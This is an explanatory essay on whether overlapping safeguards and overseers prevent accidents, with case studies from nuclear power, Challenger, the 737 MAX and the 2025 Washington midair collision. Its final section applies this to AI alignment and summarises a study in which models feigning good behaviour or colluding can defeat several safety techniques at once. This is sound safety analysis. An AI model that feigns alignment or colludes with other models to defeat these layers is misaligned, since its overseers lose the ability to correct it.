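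On a carrier, jets land on a short deck crowded with people, fuel and other aircraft. Many people watch each landing, and even junior crew members may halt operations if they see something dangerous. Downer reports that the Berkeley researchers considered redundancy a key strategy of these organisations and criticised management models that would remove it for efficiency. Edwin Hutchins found that members of navigation teams on Navy ships shared knowledge of the work and had workloads light enough to monitor and help one another. The nurses in Sydney, by contrast, had to interrupt other work to check a colleague's dose.

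Carrier crews also get frequent practice and quick feedback, because they land aircraft many times a day and can see a bad approach within seconds. A nuclear inspector may work for decades without seeing the kind of accident the rules are meant to prevent, so it is unclear how much of the carriers' success a regulator could copy.

### Institutional strength in depth

The nuclear industry has a more formal plan for overlap. The International Nuclear Safety Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets it out in IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017). The group calls the plan *institutional strength in depth*, because it applies the principles of defence in depth to institutions instead of equipment. It has three main parts:

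- **The nuclear industry.** The operator of a plant has the main responsibility for its safety.
- **The regulator.** It oversees the operator and can stop the plant from running.
- **Stakeholders.** Workers, neighbours, the media, campaign groups and parliament can apply political pressure if the operator and the regulator both fail.

The industry and the regulator also have layers of their own. The operator is the industry's innermost layer. It should have safety staff outside the plant's chain of command who report directly to the chief executive, an expert committee with independent members, and a board that questions managers about safety. Outside it, other nuclear companies in the country hold the operator to account, the World Association of Nuclear Operators sends reviewers, and bodies outside the industry, such as the IAEA, conduct international reviews.

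The plan is meant to prevent organisational forms of common-cause failure, such as poor leadership and groupthink. It also addresses the diffusion of responsibility, which the group warns may leave nobody feeling responsible if the operator does not lead its suppliers on safety.

The group argues that the public has a role in reactor safety, even though most people cannot judge it, because companies and regulators take more care when they have to explain their decisions openly.

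But several layers are not necessarily independent checks. The IAEA publication acknowledges that people may see peer reviewers as part of the industry or regulatory system they review, and that reviewers may keep some findings private to encourage frankness. The plan is also a set of recommendations, and the group does not compare accident rates between countries that follow it more and less closely.

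### What went wrong with oversight at Fukushima?

The group wrote its plan in response to the Fukushima Daiichi accident. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. A tsunami then flooded the site and disabled most of the backup supply, and three reactors melted down.

Japan already had many of the layers in the plan, including an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator, and a 2007 review of its regulatory system by an international team. The IAEA publication lists weaknesses in almost every layer, such as the plant's design, the company's internal questioning of that design, its response to outside reviewers, and the regulator's willingness to challenge the company.

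An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the root causes of the Fukushima nuclear accident were cultural and institutional, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

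At Minot, the supervisor's three sources all contained the same wrong information. In Japan, the second organisation had the right information and the authority to act on it, but its ministry had an interest in keeping nuclear power popular. A check by another organisation adds little if both organisations have the same reasons to ignore a problem.

Shared beliefs were also a problem. According to the IAEA's report on the accident, people in Japan widely assumed the country's plants were safe, so organisations tended not to question the plants' safety. Shared beliefs are harder to fix than a conflict of interest. Japan set up a new regulator outside the old ministry in 2012, but engineers in different organisations may still have the same training and rely on the same estimates of how high a tsunami can be.

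### Can more safeguards cause more accidents?

Fukushima suggests that overlap can fail to help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safeguards can also do harm. He thought accidents were inevitable in technologies that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody expects, and in a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Every added safeguard is another part that may interact unexpectedly with the rest. Downer reports that Perrow thought the space shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not predict its behaviour.

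In 1966, for example, a safety device inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core (Farnam Street, *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*). That accident could not have happened without the extra device.

Backups also need something or someone to decide when to use them. In 1989, one of the two engines on a British Midland 737 failed, the pilots shut down the other by mistake, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer points out that duplicating the part that manages the backups does not solve this problem, because another part would then have to manage the duplicates. In *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, NASA engineers Anderson, Stott and colleagues include complexity and common-cause failure among the limits.

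Organisations can create the same kind of complexity. For instance, the train operator at Talerddig had to request data about its own trains through the track owner. Each organisation added to a safety system creates more such requests and more chances for one organisation to assume another has dealt with a problem.

Perrow's theory is difficult to test, because an accident seems to confirm it but a long period without one does not refute it. Supporters of the Berkeley studies reply that well-run organisations can manage complex, tightly coupled technology safely. Air travel supports their view, since airliners have become more complex and much safer. Perrow's examples show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards usually cause more accidents than they prevent.

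### When an extra part endangers the others

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One danger was that an additional safeguard might disable all the others.

Sagan illustrates this with jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy the aircraft. Downer gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and one working engine is enough to fly. If the engines otherwise fail independently, the probability of losing an aircraft with *n* engines is

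1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The part 1 − 0.99ⁿ is the chance that at least one engine explodes, and 0.09ⁿ is the chance that all of them stop without exploding:

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop without exploding | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.80% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.07% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.95% |

An aircraft is safer with two engines than with one, three or four. Boeing made a similar comparison, using realistic failure rates, when it chose two engines for the 777.

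*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that one part induces in others from failures with a common external cause. Extra engines can do harm because each one adds a new source of induced failures. The extra cooling pumps in the earlier example never did harm, because their common causes of failure were present however many pumps there were. Similarly, an extra brake at Talerddig would have been useless, but it would not have made the rail more slippery.

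A guard who helps the attackers is the equivalent of an exploding engine. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* blames a failure to remove Sikh bodyguards from her security unit after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. It also suggests that managers who constantly praise their staff's loyalty may come to believe that betrayal happens only in other organisations.

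If one guard in 100 would betray the others, the chance of at least one traitor is about 5% in a team of five and 18% in a team of 20. But each traitor may be less dangerous in the larger team. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that if three attackers face five guards and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble. With 20 guards, one traitor should make little difference. A larger team also has enough people to ensure that nobody is alone with anything critical. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule for this purpose.

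In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation to test Sagan's argument. Security rose at first as managers hired more guards, then fell because they hired more people than they could supervise. When they expanded supervision at the same rate as hiring, security reached the intended level.

This result depends heavily on numbers that Ghaffarzadegan chose. In the model, each guard becomes 20 times more likely to be an infiltrator when the number of guards exceeds the managers' capacity by a fifth. A single infiltrator eventually makes the attackers 11 times as powerful. The simulation shows that more guards could reduce security under those assumptions, but it doesn't show that they do at real sites.

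### Do people relax when others share the work?

Sagan's second concern was shirking, or diffusion of responsibility, which may also weaken nurses' double checks. Unlike pumps, guards know about each other.

Bunn gives the numbers behind Sagan's illustration. A single guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points. Bunn then tries a milder assumption, in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's rate by 0.85 or 0.95. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping it is:

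| Guards | Rate falls by 15 points | Rate multiplied by 0.85 | Rate multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes security slightly worse, and six guards are useless. If each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, six guards are almost perfect. Bunn considers the versions in which these reductions multiply more plausible, because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not believe that six are useless. But no public data show which version is right.

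People can also try harder when others are working alongside them. Some guards at American nuclear plants told a watchdog group that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had more colleagues.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking alone wasted money but did not stop managers from reaching the intended level of security. This result follows from the model's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so enough hiring always makes up for shirking. Shirking made the infiltration problem worse, because managers had to hire more people to get the same protection.

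Agencies may respond to overlap differently from guards. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) criticises earlier theories for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed, when agencies have their own goals and choose how hard to work. One agency may leave an inspection to another, or it may compete to find the problem first.

### Challenger and the second seal

People may also take greater risks because they feel protected, which Sagan calls *overcompensation*. For example, Sagan cites research on child-resistant caps for aspirin bottles. It found that child poisonings increased after laws required the caps, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

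A more serious example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. The second was meant to hold if hot gas got past the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could prevent the first seal from working properly.

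In Sagan's account, quoted by Farnam Street, four senior Thiokol managers had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them about the second seal. They did not consider that the cold would affect both seals, as it did the next morning.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident emphasised the pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blamed the *normalisation of deviance*, in which engineers gradually came to accept seal damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Sagan replies that Vaughan does not explain why people followed the usual rules on such an unusual night. Sagan's own explanation has some support, because one manager later said they had expected the second seal to work. But managers under pressure to launch would also have welcomed a reason to stop worrying, so this testimony does not show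 which influence mattered most.

Other evidence suggests that overcompensation rarely cancels the whole benefit of a safeguard. Antilock brakes improved safety less than expected, partly because of overcompensation, but automatic emergency braking still halved rear-end crashes. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it led managers to open new facilities until they had only just enough guards, which left no margin if anything else went wrong.

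### Who could have stopped the launch?

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied Landau's ideas to NASA's organisation before and after the accident. Landau had focused on whether a system would keep working if one part failed. Heimann's theory covers two kinds of error, which for NASA would be launching an unsafe shuttle and holding back a safe one.

How an agency connects its offices matters as much as how many it has. Adding an office makes an unsafe launch less likely if every office must approve, because any one of them can stop it, but more likely if approval from any one office is enough. As with the laboratory's stopping rules, there is a trade-off, because reducing unsafe launches increases needless delays and vice versa. An agency trying to fly more often notices every needless delay but may not notice an unsafe launch that ends well by luck, so it may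 be tempted to make its offices easier to satisfy.

Thiokol and several levels of NASA management formally had to agree before *Challenger* could fly, but these were not separate checks. Thiokol's engineers did not have enough data to prove that the seals would fail, and their managers treated the lack of proof as a reason to go ahead. A sailor on an aircraft carrier, by contrast, can halt a landing without first proving that the aircraft would crash. NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear about the dispute over the seals, so their approval added nothing to the decision made below them.

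NASA reorganised its safety work after the *Challenger* accident, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable images, and managers had come to regard this as acceptable. Investigators concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the first accident. New offices and reporting lines may not help much if staff still have to prove that something is dangerous before anyone will halt operations.

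### Redundancy as a way to calculate safety

Regulators rely on redundancy even though its benefits are uncertain. Downer argues that they do so partly because redundancy makes it possible to calculate that a system is safe, as well as helping to make it safe.

The idea of redundancy goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that engineers could build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by having several machines vote on each answer. Engineers soon found that redundancy also helped them claim levels of reliability they could not test. They may be able to show in a laboratory that a part fails once in 10,000 hours, but they cannot run tests long enough to show that a system fails once in 100 million hours. Instead, they can install two of the parts and multiply the probabilities of failure. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, which is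 just as hard to test.

In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The aviation industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to interpret signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The crew managed to restart the engines and land in Jakarta. The industry had assumed that the engines would fail independently, but they all took in the same air, so the ash could stop all four.

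Downer accepts that redundancy has some use and that airliners are as safe as regulators say. The regulators' predictions are generally accurate, but mainly because new aircraft closely resemble old ones with long safety records. For a technology without such a record, regulators have to depend more on the calculation, although they have less reason to trust it.

Dividing oversight between offices can hide weak points in these calculations. If a design needs a pilot to work out which of two engines has failed, the engineers can leave pilot error out of their figures because a different part of the regulator assesses pilots. Each assessment may look satisfactory even though nobody has examined whether a pilot can do what the design requires. The braking document for the line at Talerddig had a similar gap because it relied on drivers' skill when the rails were very slippery.

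A demand for numbers can also influence the design. Downer suggests that it almost forces manufacturers to add redundancy, even when a simpler design might be safer. Political pressure can have the same effect. Sagan notes that after a disaster, leaders want to show they are doing something, and the public can see extra guards more easily than better supervision.

### How strong is the evidence?

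Almost nobody has compared similar organisations with more and less overlap. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with excellent safety records and looked for what they had in common. This method can suggest possible causes of safety, but it cannot show that overlap was one of them. If 90% of both safe and unsafe organisations had overlapping checks, researchers who visited only the safe ones would find overlap almost everywhere and might conclude that it worked. Aircraft carriers also have constant practice, strict discipline and large crews, any of which could explain their safety record.

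Accident investigations make overlapping organisations look less useful than they are, because they leave out the cases where the overlap worked. Fukushima and *Challenger* attract attention because every layer failed. A regulator making a company fix a pump gets little notice.

Vaughan (2024) comes closer to a fair comparison by examining both an organisation that failed repeatedly and one that stayed safe. The paper compares NASA's decision to launch *Challenger* with a crisis in air traffic control, and treats the two organisations as having similar operations and constraints. However, comparing two organisations cannot isolate the effect of overlap, because they differ in too many other ways.

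Experiments on guards may be more practical than experiments on governments. American nuclear sites already hold mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser-tag guns. Bunn recommends using these exercises to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. But guards know when a mock attack is coming, so they are less likely to shirk during one than on an ordinary night. Regulators could run a comparable test by giving safety documents with deliberate flaws to one reviewer, to two reviewers from the same organisation, and to two from different organisations, then counting the flaws found in each case.

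## How did both strategies fail in the 737 MAX and over Washington?

In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners pushed their noses down to prevent stalls that were not happening. Both crashed, and 346 people died. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. The airliner had a system that can tell pilots to climb away from a collision, but it was designed not to do so near the ground. Several organisations had the chance to find each weakness beforehand.

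### What MCAS was for

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. Boeing found during early testing that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, which can make it easier for a pilot to stall the aircraft. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing responded by changing the aircraft's shape and adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

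MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, and moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

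The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could meet the condition for activating it. The A330's computers on Qantas Flight 72 also acted on false data, but they compared three sensors.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and lowered the nose again. This made some sense if the aircraft really was close to a stall. But if a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose again after each correction, and these movements could add up if the pilots did not fully reverse each one.

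### Two Lion Air crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, describes how an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the crew that the aircraft was diving. The captain turned off the electric stabiliser controls, which stopped MCAS, and the crew flew on to Jakarta by hand.

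The captain then reported a warning light and messages about speed and altitude, but not the false stall warning or the automatic nose-down movements. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the wrong problem. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it, but then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

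A message that the two sensors disagreed might have interrupted this sequence of events. Boeing's certified design included this message on every MAX, but its subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT found that neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, noticed this before the MAX entered service. When Boeing found out, it decided the missing message was not a safety problem and scheduled the correction for its next display update.

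### A hazard rating that relied on pilots

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by the severity of its effects. Boeing rated false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if it continued. The NTSB notes that these assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that under this guidance pilots were expected to respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

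Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and messages about speed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, while the Lion Air pilots had several that seemed unrelated.

The rating mattered because it determined how reliable the machine had to be. Regulators generally tolerate a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Suppose MCAS activated falsely once in 100,000 hours. To meet the catastrophic limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover. If one crew in 100 failed, crashes would be 100 times as frequent as the limit allows. Boeing's simulator tests could not have shown that the crews' failure rate was anywhere near as low as one in 10,000.

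A "major" rating also required less rigorous analysis of what might cause the failure, according to Indonesian findings that AirInsight quotes. An optimistic assumption about pilots therefore reduced scrutiny of the single sensor.

### What the FAA delegated and what it knew

Under US law, the FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. But they work for the company, so they are less independent than government reviewers. On the MAX, the FAA delegated to Boeing the approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

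The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had made the MCAS software more powerful. Key certification engineers, and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed, said they did not know. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the change. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The aircraft's manuals and training materials left out MCAS, so Boeing was relying on pilots to respond correctly to software they had not been told about.

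### Between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a faulty sensor and telling pilots to turn off the electric stabiliser controls and leave them off. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

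On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began to read 59 degrees too high. The pilots discussed the cutoff switches and seem to have used them, as the directive instructed. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the switches also disabled the electric control the pilots would normally have used to raise it, so they had to keep pulling back hard. Flight data suggest that the electric control was back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS activated once more, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

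The second crew had the new instructions, but the remedy was much harder to use once the aircraft was badly out of balance. Their crash is strong evidence that the first crew's lack of knowledge of the procedure does not alone explain the first crash.

### The new trigger and the new limits on delegation

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to return in November 2020. After the Indonesian report, Boeing said MCAS would compare both sensors, according to World of Aviation. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS stays off. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Pilots now train for MCAS in a simulator.

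A single faulty sensor will now usually cause a missed intervention instead of a false one. This is a sensible trade-off because a real approach to a stall is unlikely to coincide with a sensor fault.

In December 2020 Congress also changed the rules on delegation. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval. This rule addresses the central mistake in the MCAS assessment, but it will help only if the FAA tests those assumptions under realistic conditions. The NTSB had recommended in 2019 that safety assessments consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

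The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority until 2028. It also let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual new aircraft safe to fly, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

### Why the airliner received no command to climb

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 278 feet above the Potomac River. The helicopter was flying south along the river on a training flight. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the official account.

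The jet had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates whether they are on a collision course. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look outside. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb", which pilots must follow promptly. But TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 900 feet while descending or 1,100 feet while climbing.

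Designers set these limits to prevent false interventions. In early versions, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger commands in landing aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can reduce such errors, but nobody lowered the limits.

The jet's pilots therefore received only the traffic advisory, about 19 seconds before the collision. They were then about 450 feet up and turning to align with the runway. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on an advisory alone. Many of its pilots did not know the height below which commands stopped, so they might have taken the lack of a command to mean that the danger was not serious. The crew seems to have seen the helicopter only one second before impact.

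The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa would have given the advisory about eight seconds earlier, but it has the same height limits and would also have withheld the command. When investigators let it issue commands down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

The simulation is a good reason to reconsider the limits, but it covered one accident and did not measure how often a lower limit would disrupt safe landings. NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it. ACAS Xa may make a lower limit more practical, because earlier FAA studies found that it produces 65% fewer alerts overall than TCAS. No airline was using ACAS Xa when NTSB finished its investigation, although the technical standard dates from 2018.

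### A 75-foot gap and a 100-foot error

Since TCAS gave no commands at that height, other layers had to keep the aircraft apart. The helicopter was on Route 4, which had a maximum height of 200 feet near the airport. A helicopter at that height over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther from that shore.

The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so at 278 feet the crew would have believed they were below 200. Altimeters like this estimate height from air pressure, and several small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, can add up. The likely error was larger than the gap, even before allowing for the 100 feet that standards let a pilot stray from the intended height. Of 523 helicopter flights that investigators examined on that part of the route, 260 went above the height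 limit at some point.

The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce any record of having done so for Washington.

### "Traffic in sight"

The main safeguard was *visual separation*, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and agrees to avoid it. Without visual separation, controllers at the airport would have had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, which would have caused frequent delays.

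A controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of several points of light in the night sky. The instructor on the helicopter replied almost immediately that the crew had it in sight. The NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at the wrong aircraft. The jet's crew had agreed to switch to runway 33, which only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south used, and radio interference had blocked the word "circling" in the controller's description. Later the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots briefly pressed the transmit button and blocked those words.

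The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. An automatic conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before the collision, but it had also been audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that 81% to 87% of such alerts are unnecessary, which can make controllers less responsive to the important ones. The controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight, and the crew again said it did.

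Position broadcasting could have helped both crews. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts. The helicopter was not broadcasting because its transponder had the wrong settings, which the army's check after installation should have caught. This made no difference to the jet's crew because they had no receiver. With one, they could have had an alert 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but army pilots rarely looked at the tablets when flying low, and their helmets could not play the alert sound.

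### Years of near misses

The danger had been visible in the data for years. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an aeroplane 348 times. Another FAA program generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision.

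No organisation outside the FAA had all the information. The army did not take part in the main data-sharing programme. The jet's operator did, but could not see the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft came to one another. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered a collision warning in an airliner, though one that found out changed its procedures.

Some controllers at the airport did recognise the problem, and after a near collision in 2013 they formed a group that proposed moving or closing the section of Route 4 beside the airport. Members said senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the idea. The group also asked to mark dangerous areas on pilots' charts as "hotspots", but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground.

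### What has changed since the collision?

The FAA closed that section of Route 4 in March 2025 and restricted the use of some runways while helicopters are nearby. The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA. By September, the NTSB had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had issued a directive to keep aeroplanes and helicopters apart and finished reviewing routes in four cities, but had not agreed to require ADS-B In.

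Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate unanimously passed one safety bill in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed a different bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NTSB urged lawmakers in July to reconcile the two.

### Did the institutions share an untested assumption?

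In the 737 MAX, MCAS intervened when it should not have. Over Washington, TCAS did not intervene in a real emergency because its designers had tried to avoid false interventions. Both designs left pilots to make up for the machine's error within seconds. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off alerts that made the problem hard to diagnose, and the crew of the jet over Washington had to search for a helicopter against city lights during a demanding turn. The machine and the pilots were therefore not independent safeguards in either case.

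On the MAX, Boeing and the FAA both relied on the poorly tested assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the failure quickly. A reviewer who compared Boeing's assessment with the FAA's guidance would have found that they agreed. The FAA relied on pilots again after the first crash, even though it had evidence that a crew had failed to respond as expected.

In Washington, the FAA, the army and other helicopter operators all relied on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, although researchers had already tested that assumption and found it weak. One model that the NTSB cites, based on test flights, estimates that when two aircraft approach each other at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. The NTSB had also warned about the problem after earlier collisions. The organisations mainly lacked a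 reason to act on the evidence they already had.

Each organisation also misunderstood what the others were doing. Army pilots commonly believed that staying below the route's maximum height would keep them clear of airliners, but FAA officials told investigators that the routes were never designed to do that. Each organisation was counting on protection that the other did not think it was providing, which is different from a shared mistake. Nobody had taken responsibility for the vertical gap, so it was not quite the shirking that Sagan described either.

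Institutional redundancy looked stronger than it was because the FAA filled several of the roles. It approved the route, employed the controllers, held most of the data and decided whether to accept the controllers' proposals. The NTSB was separate and had long recommended better collision warnings, but it could not order the FAA to require them.

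## Do the two strategies work for AI systems?

AI developers have borrowed defence in depth from older industries. OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans for preventing misuse. Layers of AI safeguards help only if they fail in different circumstances, and researchers have only recently begun to examine whether they do.

### Seven safeguards and seven ways to fail

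In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn compared seven techniques for *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
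- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
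- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger system.

Dung and Mai then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. They count a condition as a *failure mode* if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
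| Developers will not accept the technique's cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model starts to feign good behaviour early in its development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
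| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

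The three techniques that are easiest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five of the seven failure modes, so using them together may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only the last failure mode. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but they cost so much that Dung and Mai doubt private companies will adopt them and suggest publicly funded projects instead.

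These entries are judgements drawn from the research literature, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their text is also inconsistent with their table in places. For example, they describe iterated amplification as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion in the text, but mark it as safe from both in the table. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two.

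The table also gives no probabilities, though the risk depends heavily on them. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 10% of the time, and two techniques each fail in half of those cases and never otherwise. Each technique then fails 5% of the time overall. If their failures were fully independent, both would fail together 0.25% of the time. Because the same condition threatens both, they fail together 2.5% of the time, even if their failures are independent once the condition arises. If each technique failed in only 2% of those cases, the table would be the same, but the joint failure rate would be 0.004%.

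Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and limits on what an AI system can access. These are the safeguards most like a train's emergency brake, and they may fail under different conditions from training methods. A full set of safeguards could therefore be more diverse than the one in the table.

### Adversaries who look for the gaps

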